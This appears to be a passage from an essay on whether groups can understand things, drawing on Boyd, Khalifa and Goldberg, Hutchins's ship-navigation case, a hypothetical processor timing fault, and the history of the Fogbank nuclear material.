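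On the second view, which Boyd favours, a group can itself understand something if its members are organised in the right way. The best argument for this view is what groups can do. A laboratory can explain why a drug works and apply the explanation to related drugs, and other people treat it as an expert. If one person did all this, we would say that the person understood the drug. *Collective Understanding* (Delarivière 2020) also defends group understanding, arguing that people attribute understanding mainly on the basis of abilities. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, adds that a group can be fully responsible for its actions only if it has states such as knowledge and belief. People who blamed Intel for selling Pentiums after it had found the division error were assuming that the company itself knew about the error.

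Boyd notes that understanding seems to require grasping how things fit together, and that it is hard to see how a group could grasp anything that no member does. He compares grasping to holding a rope. Four friends can pull a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. He argues that a group can likewise grasp an explanation if its members all contribute to it and recognise that they couldn't reach it alone. But if one friend is a bodybuilder who does all the work while the others pretend to pull, only the bodybuilder has a grip on the rope. In a large organisation, whole teams can rely on each other as the friends do.

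Boyd applies this to two garages with equally good specialists. A car comes in with a noise caused by its brakes and wheel alignment together. At the first garage, the mechanics trust each other and talk. At the second, they work separately and keep rechecking each other's work. Both garages can get rid of the noise, but only the first can tell the owner what caused it, so he thinks only the first understands the noise.

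An opponent can reply that the mechanics produce understanding together without the garage itself having any. Boyd answers that the understanding of how to fix the whole car must belong to something, and since no single mechanic has it, it belongs to the group. But this assumes that such an understanding exists, which the opponent doubts. The noise isn't a clear case of group understanding either, because once the mechanics have talked, at least one of them presumably knows how the brakes and the alignment combined to cause it, and can explain this to the owner without the others.

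The third view is that groups can't literally understand, because grasping takes place in one mind. Kelp's four facts about litmus paper give this view some support. If four people each know one of the facts and share no language, none of them understands much about why the paper turned red. Putting them in the same room changes nothing until somebody sees how the facts fit together. The main objection is that this view sets a stricter test for groups than for people. We judge whether a person understands something by what they can explain and do, and a group can sometimes do the same things. A brain is also made of cells that understand nothing individually, so spreading work over many parts doesn't by itself rule out understanding.

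In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg are more cautious. They see no need to suppose that scientific communities understand things, though they don't deny that groups could. They propose that saying neuroscientists as a community understand how hunger affects aggression is a loose way of saying that at least one neuroscientist does, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated this in the way the field expects. By this standard, astronomers as a community understood the planets' orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, even though most of them rejected it. Khalifa and Goldberg accept this result, but many people will find it odd.

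They limit the proposal to whole scientific fields and take no position on laboratories or companies. If it applied to a chip maker, the company would understand the late carry as soon as one engineer understood it and had reported it properly. But the company couldn't understand the whole processor unless somebody there did, so it would no longer be an exception to the claim that nobody understands the processor.

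### A ship without its compass

Edwin Hutchins's 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild* contains the best-known evidence that a group can do thinking that no member does. It describes how the crew of a US Navy ship, which Hutchins called the USS *Palau*, worked out the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their directions by telephone. Another sailor wrote the directions in a log, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The sailors who took the sightings didn't have to use the chart, and nobody had to do trigonometry because the lines on the chart gave the position.

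One day, as the *Palau* was coming into harbour, it lost power and its gyrocompass failed. This instrument had let the sailors read directions relative to true north. Now they could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, and the crew had to do a sum for every line:

true bearing = angle from the bow + magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. If a landmark is 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass reads 10, the deviation is 2 and the variation is 14, the true bearing is their sum, 66 degrees. At first the men at the chart added the terms in varying orders and sometimes left one out. After a few dozen lines they settled into a stable division of the work that none of them had planned. Hutchins concluded that the organisation had discovered this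 solution before any of its members did.

The ship anchored safely. Boyd quotes Hutchins, who writes that "no single individual on the bridge acting alone" could have done this. Boyd takes the case as a reason to think the crew as a whole had the knowledge it needed.

The crew's work is good evidence that people and instruments can share a calculation that nobody does from beginning to end. It is weaker evidence of group understanding, partly because the men were dividing up the calculation successfully before any of them could have explained the arrangement. If asked then why the new method worked, the crew could have offered only correct positions. To count as understanding a task, a group should be able to explain what it is doing and cope when something changes, as well as succeed.

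### Three engineers and one wrong product

A processor fault can test for this. Suppose a program occasionally gets a wrong total, and three engineers each know one module of the chip and its interface:

| Module | What its interface promises |
|---|---|
| Multiplier | The right product three ticks after it starts, provided its voltage is normal |
| Power controller | Lowers the multiplier's voltage after 1,000 ticks without a multiplication, and restores it within 12 ticks of a request |
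| Scheduler | Requests power when a multiplication is on its way, and starts the multiplication when its inputs are ready |

At least 20 ticks usually pass between the request and the start. But just after a wrong branch prediction, the pipeline is nearly empty and the gap can be as short as 8 ticks. The multiplier may then start up to 4 ticks too early, at low voltage, and give a wrong product. Every module still meets its specification, because the multiplier's specification does not guarantee a correct product at low voltage.

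The engineers first have to locate the fault by tracing a wrong total every few hours to those 4 ticks. Then they have to explain it well enough to answer questions about similar cases. They should be able to say, for example, that a program that multiplies constantly is safe because the voltage never drops, and that a chip that restores the voltage within 7 ticks is also safe. Finally, they have to repair it. The scheduler could wait for the voltage, the controller could restore it faster, or the chip could keep the multiplier at full voltage and use more power. Someone also has to check that the repair causes no trouble elsewhere.

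If the three never talk, the company has all the relevant facts, but nobody can explain why the product was wrong. One person can say how long the voltage takes to recover, and another can say how short the gap can be. This counts against a generous version of the adding-up view, on which a group understands a system if, for any question about it, at least one member can answer.

If they do talk, and one of them realises that the scheduler's timing matters to the power controller, they can compare 8 with 12 and solve the problem in minutes. All three then probably understand the fault individually, which fits the views of Khalifa and Goldberg better than Boyd's. Boyd's view has an advantage only when an explanation is too long or specialised for any one person to follow, so that each member has to take some steps on trust.

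The situation is different if nobody knows that the two interfaces are related. The scheduler's documents don't mention voltage, and the power controller's don't mention branches. The engineers could compare modules systematically, but a chip with 300 modules has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. They would do better to experiment, for instance by switching off one feature at a time until the errors stop. That would lead them to the power controller's voltage-saving feature, which they could leave off permanently.

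The company would then have experts on every module and a working repair, but no explanation. It wouldn't understand the fault under any of the three views. Better cooperation wouldn't be enough by itself, because the missing fact isn't in anybody's head or files, and someone has to discover it. The industry was in this position for 22 years before Spectre. A well-organised company may make such discoveries faster, but it still lacks the explanation until it finds it.

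### Fogbank

An organisation can also lose the ability to do something it once did routinely. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the NNSA had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

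| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The NNSA identified Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks, but dropped the idea of a substitute because it had made Fogbank before |
| 2003 | Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money, resuming the next year |
| March 2005 | Target date for opening a new plant, which started about a year late |
| March 2007 | The final batches had problems, and the NNSA began developing a substitute after all |
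| September 2007 | Planned date for the first refurbished warhead |
| September 2008 | The NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead |

The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay. GAO notes that the NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that past success with a process meant the agency could repeat it.

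Official accounts differ on the cause. GAO reported that the NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make the material. The NNSA denied this in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that it had never lost the recipe and that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties, though the retirements had made them worse. GAO put much of the blame on management, because the NNSA had a sensible plan for the risk but didn't carry it out. In another post, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's findings as blaming poor planning and management at least as much as the lack of trained staff. So the $69 million can't be attributed to lost knowledge alone.

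TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the technical cause, as described in a 2009 article from the Los Alamos laboratory's official weapons journal. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank was purer than the old and didn't work as it should, because an impurity in the old material had been essential. They had to change the process to restore the impurity.

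Nobody had documented or controlled this impurity in the original process, so the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had apparently depended on it without knowing. Their cleaning method left enough of it behind each time. Better records of what they knew wouldn't have included it. If the retired staff had come back and worked exactly as before, they might have made good Fogbank again, but they probably couldn't have said why it was good.

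The old organisation's success therefore depended on its documents, on its people's experience and on habits whose importance nobody had noticed. Organisations can try to preserve the first two. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes programmes to preserve knowledge about weapons and share it with new staff. But records and training can pass on only what somebody has noticed, and people may not notice that a habit matters until they change it.

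The new team had less experience, but by 2008 it understood Fogbank better than the old team in at least one respect, because it knew what the impurity did. The old team could make good Fogbank, but it couldn't have predicted that cleaner material would be worse. It therefore understood Fogbank just as well if making it well is enough for understanding, but not if a group must also be able to say what would happen under different conditions.

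A chip maker can depend on such a habit too. Suppose the three engineers' power controller came from an earlier chip with a longer pipeline, where the gap before a multiplication was always at least 12 ticks. The controller would have worked on that chip for years. Its designers might never have written down that it needed the 12 ticks, because no multiplication had ever arrived sooner.
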